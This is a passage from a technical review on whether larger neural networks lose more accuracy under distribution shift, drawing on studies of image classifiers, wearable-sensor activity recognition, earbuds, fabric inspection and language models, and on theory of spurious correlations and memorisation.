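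However, their other results for these networks don't fit that explanation well. All five DeiT3 networks had an accuracy of 91% or 92% on generated images without any shift. At the strongest shift, accuracy rose with each increase in size, from 77% for the smallest to 81% for the largest. The drop in accuracy therefore shrank from 15 to 11 points, although the networks had nearly equal accuracy without shift. Both findings could be right if the correlation used in-distribution accuracy on real ImageNet photographs, and that accuracy varied more. Still, five networks from one family are weak evidence for separating the effect of size from that of accuracy.

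### Datasets where more size doesn't help

A network can score well in-distribution by relying on a spurious cue, such as the background behind an animal. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested whether larger networks avoid this. They trained ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 from scratch on three image datasets. For each size, they tried four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

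Adding layers didn't help on Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, or on Camelyon17, where networks are trained to detect tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and tested on images from a fourth. On FMoW, a set of satellite images, ResNet-101 did better than ResNet-50, but ResNet-152 did no better than ResNet-101. The benefit of size on ImageNet therefore doesn't carry over to every dataset, though these results don't show larger networks falling further.

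Li and colleagues mainly studied generative classifiers, which learn what images with each label look like and pick the label under which a given image is most probable. An ordinary classifier instead learns the probability of each label given an image. For images, they used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. To classify an image, they added noise to it, had the model remove the noise once for each possible label, and chose the label that gave the smallest error.

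The table gives accuracy in percent. For Waterbirds, CelebA, FMoW and CivilComments, "under shift" means accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst.

| Dataset | Ordinary, in-distribution | Ordinary, under shift | Generative, in-distribution | Generative, under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4 | 50.5 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
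| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 53.3 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative image classifier has 395 million parameters, about 15 times as many as ResNet-50, but its score fell less on Camelyon17, by 7.5 points compared with 16.9 for the ordinary network. On FMoW its score fell more, by 27.0 points compared with 23.6, but was still higher under shift. Its scores with and without shift lay on the same line as those of the ordinary networks, so the larger fall is roughly what we would expect given its higher starting score.

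Size doesn't seem to explain the generative classifier's advantage. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues gave both methods the same architecture and number of parameters, and the generative one still did much better on the worst subgroup (61.4% against 35.7%). They think that once an ordinary network can label most training examples correctly from a spurious cue, those examples change its weights very little, while a generative model keeps learning about the other features because it has to account for the whole input. Measurements during training supported this explanation. The weight changes due to typical examples quickly shrank towards zero for the ordinary network but not for the generative one.

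The advantage isn't universal. In simulated data, Li and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers did better when the features that determine the label were less reliable. Dünkel and colleagues tested a diffusion classifier on snow and cartoon shifts, and its accuracy dropped by 10.6 points on average, compared with 7 for an ordinary transformer and 5 for an MAE network. Diffusion classifiers are also very slow because they process each image many times for each label.

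Li and colleagues then varied the size of the generative classifiers. Larger ones did better on FMoW and CivilComments, both in-distribution and under shift. But on Camelyon17, a model 5.5 times as large did significantly worse on data from the new hospital. This is one of the clearest published cases of the effect that Khaked and colleagues proposed. Li and colleagues explain it similarly, saying that the larger model overfitted because training data was limited.

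### When higher accuracy goes with lower accuracy under shift

The effect of size is hard to judge on Camelyon17 because results vary so much. Miller and colleagues trained many networks that all had about 95% accuracy on the original hospitals. On the new hospital, their accuracy ranged from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%. The spread remained large even after averaging ten training runs of each network, though strongly varying the training images reduced it. With this much variation, either of two generative models could score higher by chance. The same pattern across several runs at three or four sizes would be more convincing.

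The dataset is still relevant because its shift resembles a change of watch. Its images come from a few hospitals that prepare and scan tissue differently, much as two brands of watch record the same movement differently. ImageNet's photographs come from a huge variety of cameras, so a network has less chance to learn the quirks of one device. This may be why ImageNet gives such regular lines, and it is a reason not to assume that its results apply to wristbands.

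On some datasets, models with higher in-distribution scores do worse under shift. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports this for Camelyon17 and for four of five other datasets. The best in-distribution score can therefore be a bad guide to which network to use. The models in these experiments differed in random seed and in how long they had trained, so the results don't show that a larger network would do worse.

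In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) described one way this can happen. If some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many nuisance features, which are unrelated to the right label, a model can use those features to fit the wrong labels. That may do little harm on data from the same source, but a shift that changes the nuisance features can then cause many errors. Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's error under shift in this situation. Activity data could meet both conditions, since people often mark the start and end of an activity imprecisely and a wrist sensor also records a lot of unrelated movement.

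### Language models

Studies of language models often test something other than a natural change in the inputs, so their results need more interpretation. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They proved a bound on the error of a simplified one-layer transformer when the tasks it meets differ from the expected ones:

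$$R_\rho \le L + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + \text{a small term}$$

Here $\rho$ is the size of the shift (unrelated to the $\rho$ of effective robustness), $L$ is the error without a shift, $d$ is the number of input features and $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt. The symbol $m$ stands for the width of an attention head, a part of the network that decides which earlier inputs to use. If the second term may add at most $\epsilon$ to the error, then

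$$\rho \le \frac{\epsilon}{C_1}\sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}$$

so doubling $m$ raises the tolerable shift by about 41%. This is a guarantee that improves with size. It doesn't rule out that a particular small model does better than a particular large one, because the actual error can be well below the bound.

Zhang and colleagues then tested 21 real language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model a few labelled examples, such as messages marked safe or unsafe, and switched some of the labels. A model's "safe radius" was the largest share of switched labels at which it was still more than 70% accurate.

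| Models | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, 8 examples | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 and 3 billion, 8 examples | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 and 7 billion, 4 examples | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Cerebras-GPT, 0.59 and 1.3 billion | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The smallest Qwen model has heads half as wide as the others, so going from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters doubled $m$. The safe radius rose by 16%, well short of the 41% that growth proportional to $\sqrt{m}$ would give. Above 3 billion parameters it stopped rising. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 3-billion model's result to its 36 layers, compared with 28 for the 7-billion one. But the larger Cerebras model, with 24 layers, did worse than the smaller one, with 12, so extra depth doesn't consistently help. The difference of 0.03 between the two Qwen models is also small for an average of three runs.

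The measure favours accurate models, because a model that scores below 70% with correct examples gets a safe radius near zero. Across the 21 models, safe radius and accuracy with correct examples had a correlation of 0.90. A model that still answers correctly when most of its examples are wrong also can't be learning much from those examples. It may already be able to recognise unsafe messages without them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which models resist misleading examples than of which ones cope with a new kind of input.

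Search engines provide a test closer to natural shift. *Dense retrieval* systems turn queries and documents into lists of numbers and return the documents whose numbers best match the query. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports that larger models did better on unfamiliar data in both English and Chinese, following a power law, but that performance on familiar data improved faster. If both are measured on the same scale, the gap between them grows with size even though the larger model does better on both, as with models A and B. This may be a common way for larger models to "fall further". Slower improvement on unfamiliar data doesn't by itself show that anything in the network became more vulnerable, though the paper suggests that extra parameters might add vulnerable neurons.

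The link between model size and robustness is less consistent under deliberate attacks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three reward models, which score how good a text is, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion model was generally the hardest to fool by editing the text, but attacks that inserted whole sentences succeeded more often on larger models. All three were trained on 26 million comparisons between texts, but they started from different releases of the Llama language model, so their earlier training may have differed as well as their size. Deliberate attacks are also a much harsher test than a change of data source, because the attacker searches for the model's weaknesses.

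### Models that combine images and text

Some of the strongest recent evidence that larger models are less robust comes from models that answer questions about images. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested the Qwen3-VL family on multiple-choice questions from SEEDBench, using both the original images and altered versions, such as images with text placed over them. Larger models were generally more accurate on the unaltered images, but all of them were less robust than the smallest, which has 2 billion parameters. When text was placed over the images, the 4-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 2-billion-parameter model, even though it was more accurate on the unaltered images.

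A model can change many of its answers while losing little accuracy. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, text over the image turns six right answers into wrong ones and four wrong answers into right ones. The model has changed 10% of its answers, but its accuracy has fallen by only two points. In these tests, both kinds of change generally became more common as models grew. The larger models were therefore less stable, which matters to anyone who needs consistent answers, but their accuracy may have fallen by much less than the share of answers that changed.

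Whether size helps can also depend on how a model learns. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measured how strongly image models of different sizes in two families react to ordinary changes in an image. In the CLIP family, which learns from images with captions, larger models were generally less robust. In the DINOv2 family, which learns from images alone, larger models were more robust. Dünkel and colleagues found the reverse for the two largest DINOv2 sizes when they measured lost accuracy, with the giant network doing worse than the large one. So even for the same pair of networks, the effect of size can depend on whether researchers measure the model's reaction to a change or the mistakes that follow.

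## Do simpler models hold up better on sensor data and other small datasets?

Image networks are often trained on a million or more photographs, and larger ones mostly lose no more accuracy under shift than smaller ones. A wearable-sensor dataset may contain only ten to thirty people. With so little data, a large network may learn more patterns that hold only for those people and devices, so small models could have an advantage that doesn't show up on ImageNet.

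A model for sensor data can be simple because it has few parameters, or because it receives hand-crafted features and learns only how to combine them. Comparisons between "simple" and "deep" models often change both the parameter count and the features, which makes it easy to attribute an effect of the features to small size.

### Hand-crafted and learned features

In *Comparing Handcrafted Features and Deep Neural Representations for Domain Generalization*, Bento, Rebelo and colleagues (2022) resampled five public activity datasets to 50 Hz and kept the five activities they shared: walking, running, sitting, standing and using stairs. Three convolutional networks learned directly from five-second windows. Two simpler classifiers received 192 hand-crafted features per window. One was logistic regression, which adds up the features with a learned weight for each, and the other was a small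 neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units.

They tested every model in four ways. The test without a shift used a random 30% of the windows. The other three used people who were absent from training, with models trained on other people from the same dataset, on the four other datasets, or on a single other dataset. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Model | No shift | New people | Trained on four other datasets | Trained on one other dataset | Average under shift | Fall |
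|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest convolutional network | 92.1 | 79.7 | 63.7 | 45.2 | 62.9 | 29.2 |
| Standard convolutional network | 92.1 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 48.3 | 65.3 | 26.8 |
| ResNet | 92.5 | 81.2 | 67.2 | 46.6 | 65.0 | 27.5 |
| ResNet with hand-crafted features added | 93.8 | 84.7 | 67.9 | 47.7 | 66.8 | 27.0 |
| Hand-crafted features, small neural network | 92.9 | 87.1 | 70.1 | 51.5 | 69.6 | 23.3 |
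| Hand-crafted features, logistic regression | 90.5 | 87.1 | 71.9 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 20.5 |

Logistic regression had the lowest score without a shift and the highest average score under shift. But the simplest convolutional network was the worst model under shift, so a simple design alone didn't help. (It has only two convolutional layers, but its output layer has a separate weight for every filter at every position in the window, so it may still have many parameters.)

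The two classifiers with hand-crafted features receive the same input, so comparing them is a cleaner test of model size. With five activities, logistic regression has 192 × 5 + 5 = 965 parameters. The small neural network has 25,349, about 26 times as many and close to TinyHAR's total. Their average scores under shift differ by less than half a point. The neural network's score falls 2.8 points further, but almost all of the extra drop comes from its higher starting score.

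The fairest comparison between hand-crafted and learned features is between the small neural network and the ResNet, because they score within half a point of each other without a shift. Under shift, the small network is 4.6 points better. Bento and colleagues think hand-crafted features are more stable because people chose them in advance from knowledge of movement, while a network that learns its own features can pick up spurious cues from its training data.

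They also say that the ranking of the two models reverses as the test data move further from the training data. In their table, though, logistic regression already has its largest lead over the ResNet at the first step, 5.9 points on new people. The lead shrinks slightly as the shift grows, to 4.7 points after training on four other datasets and 4.4 after training on one.

In HARVAR, Khaked and colleagues measured each drop in score from a baseline on new people. With the same baseline here, logistic regression loses 15.1 points and the ResNet 13.9 when trained on four other datasets instead. When trained on only one other dataset, they lose 36.1 and 34.6 points. Hand-crafted features therefore scored higher on unfamiliar datasets because they worked better on new people. They didn't reduce the extra loss from changing the dataset, with its different devices and body positions.

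The random split probably explains part of this. It puts windows from the same person's recording in both the training and test data, so a network can gain accuracy by learning how that person walks, but it loses this gain on new people. Hand-crafted features summarise each window in a few dozen numbers per channel, which may leave less personal detail to learn. The results for networks that received both kinds of input fit this explanation. Adding hand-crafted features raised the three networks' scores on new people by 3.6 to 5.5 points, but changed the two larger networks' scores on other datasets by about a point or less.

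Hand-crafted features don't protect against every shift, either, as Banos and colleagues found with self-placed sensors.

### Can training methods close the gap?

If networks' performance drops further because they overfit, it should help to use regularisation, meaning training methods that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Bento, Rebelo and colleagues (2023) tried six such methods on the same five datasets in *Exploring Regularization Methods for Domain Generalization in Accelerometer-Based Human Activity Recognition*.

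The most successful was Mixup, which trains a network on weighted averages of pairs of examples and their labels. It raised the ResNet's average score under shift from 65.0 to 66.5, about as much as adding hand-crafted features did, but still 3.5 points below logistic regression. The average hides an uneven effect:

| Model | New people | Trained on four other datasets | Trained on one other dataset |
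|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 81.2 | 67.2 | 46.6 |
| ResNet with Mixup | 81.7 | 71.2 | 46.6 |
| Logistic regression on hand-crafted features | 87.1 | 71.9 | 51.0 |

Mixup removed most of the gap when the training data came from four datasets but had no effect when they came from one. This is probably because averaging windows from different datasets produces examples that lie between two devices or positions, while averaging windows from one dataset produces nothing unfamiliar. With Mixup, going from testing on new people to training on four other datasets lowered the ResNet's score by 10.5 points, compared with 15.1 for logistic regression. The regularised ResNet was therefore more robust by the measure that Khaked and colleagues used.

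However, mixup did not change the standard convolutional network's average, and the scores vary by several points between datasets. The ResNet's four-point gain would be more convincing if it appeared in a second architecture.

### Small models for earbuds

*Auritus* (Saha, Sandha and colleagues, 2022), a study of earbuds, seems to show the opposite of what Khaked and colleagues proposed, with small models losing more accuracy on new people. Saha and colleagues recorded 45 volunteers doing nine activities while wearing earbuds with motion sensors. They compared five conventional classifiers, such as decision trees and support vector machines, with five lightweight ones built for tiny processors. As they left more people out of training, the lightweight models' accuracy on those people dropped by about 11.8% more on average. Saha and colleagues suggest that small models overfit to particular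 people because they have too few spare weights to learn what all wearers have in common. Khaked and colleagues, however, used overfitting to explain why large networks lose more accuracy.

The models in this comparison differed in their input as well as their size. The conventional classifiers received 241 hand-crafted features from ten-second windows. Three of the lightweight models received raw readings from five-second windows, and the other two received only ten features. Saha and colleagues found that longer windows improved every classifier, and that short windows hurt the three models using raw data most. Both findings suggest that the input caused much of the difference. Fast vibrations probably don't explain it, because the earbuds filtered out frequencies above 5 Hz. Leaving out more people also shrinks the training set, so the test partly measures how well each model learns from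 less data.

The results were different in a second test from the same study, which left out one person at a time. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models.

| Model | Input | Size | Known people | New person | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 241 features | 22,500 kB | 99.9 | 91.0 | 8.9 |
| Bagged decision trees | 241 features | 5,700 kB | 100.0 | 90.0 | 10.0 |
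| Neural network, 50 hidden units | 241 features | 418 kB | 99.8 | 87.7 | 12.1 |
| FastGRNN (a compact recurrent network) | Raw readings | 13 kB | 97.6 | 91.0 | 6.6 |
| FastRNN (a simpler version) | Raw readings | 6 kB | 98.3 | 86.7 | 11.6 |
| Bonsai (a compact decision tree) | 10 features | 15 kB | 80.3 | 78.7 | 1.6 |

FastGRNN matched the support vector machine on new people despite being about 1,700 times smaller. The five types of conventional model fell by an average of 12.0 points, and the five lightweight types by 8.2. Bonsai fell very little, but it was much less accurate than FastGRNN on both known and new people.

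The scores for known people may also be too high. Each ten-second window starts half a second after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share 95% of their readings. If the split was random, many test windows had near-copies in the training data, and a large model that memorised those copies would score close to 100%. The drop in its score on a new person would then look bigger than it should.

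### Changing only the size

The clearest tests of size keep the design and the input fixed. One way to do this is pruning, which removes most of a network's weights. Bento and colleagues (2023) used a version called sparse training, which sets more and more weights to zero while the network learns. Only a tenth of the weights remained at the end. The scores under shift below are averages over the tests on new people and the tests with training on four other datasets.

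| Network | Weights kept | No shift | Under shift | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | All | 92.5 | 74.2 | 18.3 |
| ResNet | 10% | 92.5 | 74.0 | 18.5 |
| Standard convolutional network | All | 92.1 | 73.9 | 18.2 |
| Standard convolutional network | 10% | 92.0 | 73.4 | 18.6 |

Removing nine tenths of the weights made the fall slightly larger, by 0.2 points in one network and 0.4 in the other. If the number of weights made these networks fragile, the sparse versions should have done noticeably better, so the number of weights mattered little here. However, a sparse network keeps all its layers and may keep most of its filters, so a shallower or narrower network might have behaved differently.

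In the earbud study, Saha and colleagues also compared five versions of a temporal convolutional network, which applies widely spaced filters to the signal. An automatic search fitted each version to a different processor. The versions had four to eight layers and needed 7.5 to 12.3 million operations per prediction. On a new person, their accuracy fell by 13.0, 11.0, 17.7, 14.6 and 12.1 points, in order of increasing depth. The number of operations had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.01).

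In a study of fabric inspection, larger networks' scores dropped more under shift than smaller networks' scores, but were no lower. For *Increasing the Generalization of Supervised Fabric Anomaly Detection Methods to Unseen Fabrics*, Rippel, Zwinge and Merhof (2022) photographed 38 woven fabrics and trained networks to find defects, leaving out one fabric at a time for testing. A new fabric is a shift because the background pattern changes while the task stays the same.

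The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise how well a network finds defects without raising false alarms. A perfect detector scores 100. All these networks were pretrained on ImageNet and used AugMix, which randomly distorts training images.

| Network | Parameters | Known fabrics | Unseen fabrics | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 93.0 | 85.4 | 7.6 |
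| EfficientNet-B2 | 9.2 million | 94.8 | 85.8 | 9.0 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 19 million | 95.2 | 85.6 | 9.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 88.8 | 83.2 | 5.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | 89.2 | 83.6 | 5.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 83.6 | 82.0 | 1.6 |

The EfficientNets follow the pattern that Khaked and colleagues described. The drop in score from known to unseen fabrics grows from 7.6 to 9.6 points as the network gets larger. But all of that increase comes from better scores on known fabrics, while scores on unseen fabrics stay within half a point. A manufacturer that chose B0 for its smaller drop would gain nothing on unseen fabrics and lose about two points on known ones. Without AugMix, the drops are closer together, at 9.8, 10.2 and 10.5 points.

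The ResNets showed the opposite pattern. The largest one's score fell least because it was already low on known fabrics, and it was also the lowest on unseen ones. Rippel and colleagues concluded that greater complexity neither helped nor harmed. That seems right for scores on unseen fabrics, which varied so much from one fabric to the next (a standard deviation of about 15 points) that differences of half a point between models mean little.

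The larger EfficientNets also trained on larger crops, 260 and 380 pixels wide instead of 224, from photographs at the same resolution. This is like giving a network a longer window at the same sampling rate, so the comparison varies input size as well as network size.

Larger networks had a clearer advantage on muscle signals. In *HAROOD*, a benchmark for activity recognition under shift, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) used 15 training methods to train small, medium and large networks to recognise gestures from the electrical activity of muscles. The table shows percentage accuracy under shift for five of these methods.

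| Training method | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 66.2 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
| Mixup | 54.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| CORAL (makes features from different training groups look alike) | 70.5 | 72.8 | 72.6 |
| VREx (penalises unequal errors between groups) | 71.1 | 72.6 | 61.6 |
| Fish (favours weight changes that help every group) | 77.5 | 76.9 | 76.0 |

The large network beat the small one with 12 of the 15 methods, but the highest score came from the small network trained with Fish, almost six points above the large network with plain training. Lu and colleagues suggest that large networks benefit most from methods such as Mixup that vary the training data, while methods that align features also work well in small ones. All these scores were measured under shift, so we can't tell from them which network's performance fell further, but they show that a bigger network can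 be the better choice even on a dataset of 36 people.

### A shift that every network failed

All the models so far kept some of their accuracy. *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested graph neural networks, which make predictions about items by combining information from linked items, on a much harsher shift. It used an artificial graph of 500 items, each described by six random numbers and linked to its five most similar neighbours. The value to predict was a weighted sum of the six numbers plus a little noise. In the test graph, the average of the inputs moved by about five standard deviations, far outside anything in training, and their spread changed too.

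| Network | Parameters | Growth in squared error | Correlation with true values, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small graph convolutional network | 1,000 | 249 times | 0.81, 0.18 |
| Large graph convolutional network | 66,000 | 133 times | 0.75, 0.09 |
| Small graph attention network | 5,000 | 316 times | 0.84, 0.23 |
| Large graph attention network | 530,000 | 48 times | 0.80, 0.21 |

Yan and colleagues emphasise that extra capacity didn't prevent the collapse. Errors did grow less in their large networks, but this is weak evidence that size helped. Only the large networks used dropout and batch normalisation, two common training aids, and errors varied enormously between runs. The large convolutional network also ended up with the worst correlation.

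In this set-up, a simple model would easily do best if its form matched the problem. The true relationship is a weighted sum, and the shift doesn't change it, so an ordinary linear regression on the six numbers would have found the weights from the training data and kept predicting well on the test graph. A model of the same size with the wrong form would not. Hand-crafted features may help activity recognisers in a similar way, when the people who choose them know something about movement that stays true for new wearers.

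### What matters more than size

The variety of the training data had a much larger effect than anything else in the experiments by Bento and colleagues. Training on four other datasets instead of one raised the ResNet's score by 20.7 points and logistic regression's by 21.0, though these gains reflect the larger quantity of data as well as its variety. By comparison, the most and least robust models differed by only about seven points on average.

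More varied training data doesn't always add to the benefit of other methods. In the fabric study, training on all 38 fabrics instead of 21 raised EfficientNet-B0's score on unseen fabrics from 81.7 to 84.0. With AugMix, which distorts the training images, the same change lowered the score from 85.9 to 84.6. AugMix may already have supplied some of the variety that the extra fabrics would add.

Pretraining, which means training a network on other data first, also helped on fabrics. With standard training and no AugMix, starting from ImageNet weights raised EfficientNet-B0's score from 86.2 to 93.5 on known fabrics and from 82.3 to 83.8 on unseen ones. The fall from known to unseen fabrics grew from 3.9 to 9.7 points, even though the network improved on both. The number of parameters didn't change, so a larger fall can have causes other than size.

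On phone data, pretraining gave smaller and less reliable gains. Napoli and Borin ran more than 410,000 experiments using DAGHAR, a collection of phone datasets in a common format, and data from phones worn in different positions. They tested four networks with several pretraining methods, architectural changes and training objectives. Every window was three seconds long and sampled at 20 Hz, so the sampling rate couldn't affect the comparison. The best pretraining method used only the training datasets and raised accuracy under shift by 0.4 points on average across all settings, while the other methods lowered it slightly.

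The most consistent single improvement came from dynamic domain generalisation, an architectural change that stores several versions of each filter and mixes them differently for each input. It raised accuracy by an average of 1.2 points and beat the unmodified network in 57.5% of runs. The extra filters add parameters, so here the more complex network was usually a little more robust.

The four networks differ in design as well as size. The table gives their percentage accuracy with plain training and with the best combination of methods Napoli and Borin found for each.

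| Network | New dataset, plain | New dataset, best | New position, plain | New position, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-PFF (convolutional) | 68.2 | 70.2 | 48.6 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-SE-5 (convolutional) | 70.8 | 73.0 | 48.7 | 54.9 |
| TS2Vec (convolutional) | 68.7 | 71.6 | 49.0 | 58.5 |
| IMU-Transformer | 63.0 | 72.5 | 43.8 | 53.4 |

With plain training, the transformer looks like a poor choice for a new dataset, almost eight points behind the best network. A different training method and an architectural change bring it within half a point, so someone who tested only plain training could easily blame the transformer's design for the gap. The best results are somewhat optimistic because Napoli and Borin picked the winners from 260 combinations by their scores on the test data.

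In HAROOD, too, a method's performance depends on the network it is used with. ERM++, an improved form of plain training, ranked first of 16 methods with a convolutional network and 14th with a transformer. Lu and colleagues also tested a language model with about 120 billion parameters on recognising activities from raw readings, without training it for the task. It was right about 5.5% of the time, worse than random guessing among the twelve activities, while their trained compact networks reached 65 to 67%. The language model, released in 2025, is no longer among the most capable, but the result shows that a huge number of parameters helps little without suitable training.

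When training stops can matter more than which network is used. Researchers usually save a network at many points during training and keep the version that does best on held-out data from the training sources. Napoli and Borin compared this version with the one from the same training run that did best on the new data, which a developer couldn't identify in practice. On new phone positions, their strongest combinations of three methods gained 2.0 points over plain training with the usual choice, and would have gained 7.6 with the ideal one. On new datasets, the gains were 2.3 and 4.3 points.

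The two versions have the same number of parameters and used the same training data, but they differ by more than five points on new positions. Khaked and colleagues also chose when to stop training in the usual way, so a difference between two of their networks could partly reflect when each one stopped.

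## Can overfitting explain a larger fall?

Khaked and colleagues used overfitting to explain why performance falls further in large networks under input shift, while Saha and colleagues used it to explain a larger fall in small networks. Both explanations could be right, because researchers use "overfitting" to mean at least three different things.

"Overfitting" can mean three things. In the textbook sense, a network overfits when it scores much higher on its training data than on new data from the same source. It can also mean memorising exceptions, where the network learns a rule that fits most of the training examples and stores the right answers for the others individually. Finally, a network can overfit to its training conditions by learning a regularity that holds for the watch, wearers or hospital the training data came from, but not elsewhere.

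A network can fail under input shift without overfitting. For example, it might recognise walking by the rattle of a loose watch strap. If it does equally well on its training windows and on new windows from the same watch, it hasn't overfitted in the textbook sense, but it will still fail on a watch with a tight strap.

### The gap between training data and new data

Consider two networks with these scores:

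| Network | Training data | New person, old watch | New person, new watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 86 | 50 |
| B | 88 | 86 | 75 |

Network A has a gap of 13 points between training data and new data from the old watch, and B has a gap of 2. A also falls further on the new watch, by 36 points compared with 11. A's larger gap doesn't explain the extra fall of 25 points, because any harm from fitting individual training windows too closely would already have lowered A's score on new people with the old watch, where it matches B. The extra fall must come from something else A learned that works for new people only when they wear the old watch, which is overfitting to the training conditions. This kind of overfitting may occur alongside a large gap, but the gap doesn't explain it. Fitting individual windows too closely can even make the fall smaller, because it lowers the score from which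 the fall starts.

In HARVAR, a change of wrist reduced performance much more with the Bluesense than with the Empatica, although their in-distribution scores were about the same. Overfitting in the textbook sense can't account for that difference, so overfitting can explain it only in one of the word's other two senses.

### Memorising the exceptions

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-developed account of how a larger network could be less robust. A small example with made-up counts shows the mechanism.

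Suppose a team trains a network on 1,000 windows of data from one watch, half recorded during walking and half while making a salad. The strap usually rattles during walking and rarely otherwise. The network could classify the windows by the rattle or by the swing of the arm, which gives the wrong answer for one window in ten.

| Group | Windows | Mistakes by the rattle rule | Mistakes by the swing rule |
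|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, rattle | 480 | 0 | 48 |
| Walking, no rattle | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Salad, no rattle | 480 | 0 | 48 |
| Salad, rattle | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 100 |

On new windows from the same watch, the rattle rule is right 96% of the time and the swing rule 90%. On a watch that rattles equally often during both activities, the rattle rule drops to 50%, while the swing rule stays at 90%.

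Suppose a small network has room for only one rule. Ordinary training counts every mistake equally, so the small network learns the rattle rule, which makes 40 mistakes compared with the swing rule's 100. A large network has room to get all 1,000 windows right, either by learning the rattle rule and memorising 40 windows or by learning the swing rule and memorising 100. If training favours solutions that need less memorising, the large network also learns the rattle rule. Both networks then fail on the new watch, so size makes no difference.

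Now suppose the team knows which windows contain a rattle and gives each of the four groups equal weight in training. A mistake on one of the rare windows then counts 24 times as much as a mistake on a common one. The rattle rule has a weighted error of 50%, compared with 10% for the swing rule, so the small network learns to use the swing. The large network makes no mistakes on the training data with either solution, so the new weights have no effect and it still relies on the rattle and 40 memorised windows. The smaller network is therefore more robust, which it was not under the original weights.

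Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in photographs. On CelebA, where blond men are the rare group, they trained ResNets of increasing width. On Waterbirds, they passed the output of a fixed ResNet-18 through 1 to 10,000 random features and trained only the final classifier. They also ran a simulation with 3,000 examples, 10% of which contradicted the cue. The table gives the worst group's error as a percentage.

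| Data | Equal group weights, best small model | Equal group weights, models with no training errors | Ordinary training, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6 | Over 60 | Over 50 |
| Waterbirds | 26.6 | 42.4 at best | About 44 |
| Simulation | 28.5 | About 55 | Over 48 |

With equal group weights, the large models had a lower average error but a much higher error in the worst group. With ordinary training, models of every size did badly.

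In the simulation, extra size hurt only when examples that contradicted the spurious cue were rare and the cue was a cleaner signal than the true feature. When the researchers replaced the cue with noise, or made half of the examples contradict it, a large model had the best worst-group score.

For a linear classifier with added noise features that it can use for memorising, Sagawa and colleagues proved why. Among all the weight settings that fit the training data, training without a penalty on the weights settles on the one with the smallest total squared weight (after a suitable scaling). Memorising an example takes extra weight. If $w_{\text{cue}}$ is a solution that uses the cue and $w_{\text{true}}$ is any solution that uses only the true feature, then

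$$\|w_{\text{cue}}\|^2 \le a + b\,\frac{n_{\text{exceptions}}}{\sigma^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|w_{\text{true}}\|^2 \ge c\,\frac{n_{\text{all}}}{\sigma^2}$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants and $\sigma^2$ is the size of the noise features. The cost of using the cue grows with the number of exceptions, and the cost of using the noisier true feature grows with the number of all examples. When exceptions are rare enough, the cue costs less. In the proof they make up at most one example in about 2,000, which is much rarer than in the simulation.

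The same reasoning suggests that discarding most of the ordinary examples would help. If the team with the watch keeps only 20 windows from each group, a model using the rattle rule must still memorise 40 windows, but one using the swing rule must memorise only 8. On CelebA, a large model trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than that of the best small model trained on all the data.

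Both remedies require knowing what the spurious cue is. Nobody has marked which HARVAR windows contain a quirk of the wristband, so nobody could have weighted the training data by it. The column for ordinary training is therefore the closest to the wearable experiments, and it shows no advantage for smaller models.

### Does size hurt in ordinary training?

The watch example depends on the swing rule making 100 mistakes. Suppose instead that the swing rule is always right but takes longer to learn. A small network would learn the rattle rule first, then have to switch to the swing rule to fix its last 40 mistakes. A large network could memorise those 40 examples and never learn the swing rule. The large network would then be less robust even with ordinary training.

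Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues studied almost this situation in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024). Their simulated data had a reliable true feature and a spurious cue that was quicker to learn but right for only 90% of the training examples. When examples had no random features of their own, the model learned the cue first and later switched to the true feature, so it did well on new examples where the cue was wrong. When each example did have its own random features, the model used them to memorise the training exceptions and kept relying on the cue. They proved that, with such random features, a linear model with a vanishing weight penalty and a very large training set follows the cue almost every time on new data.

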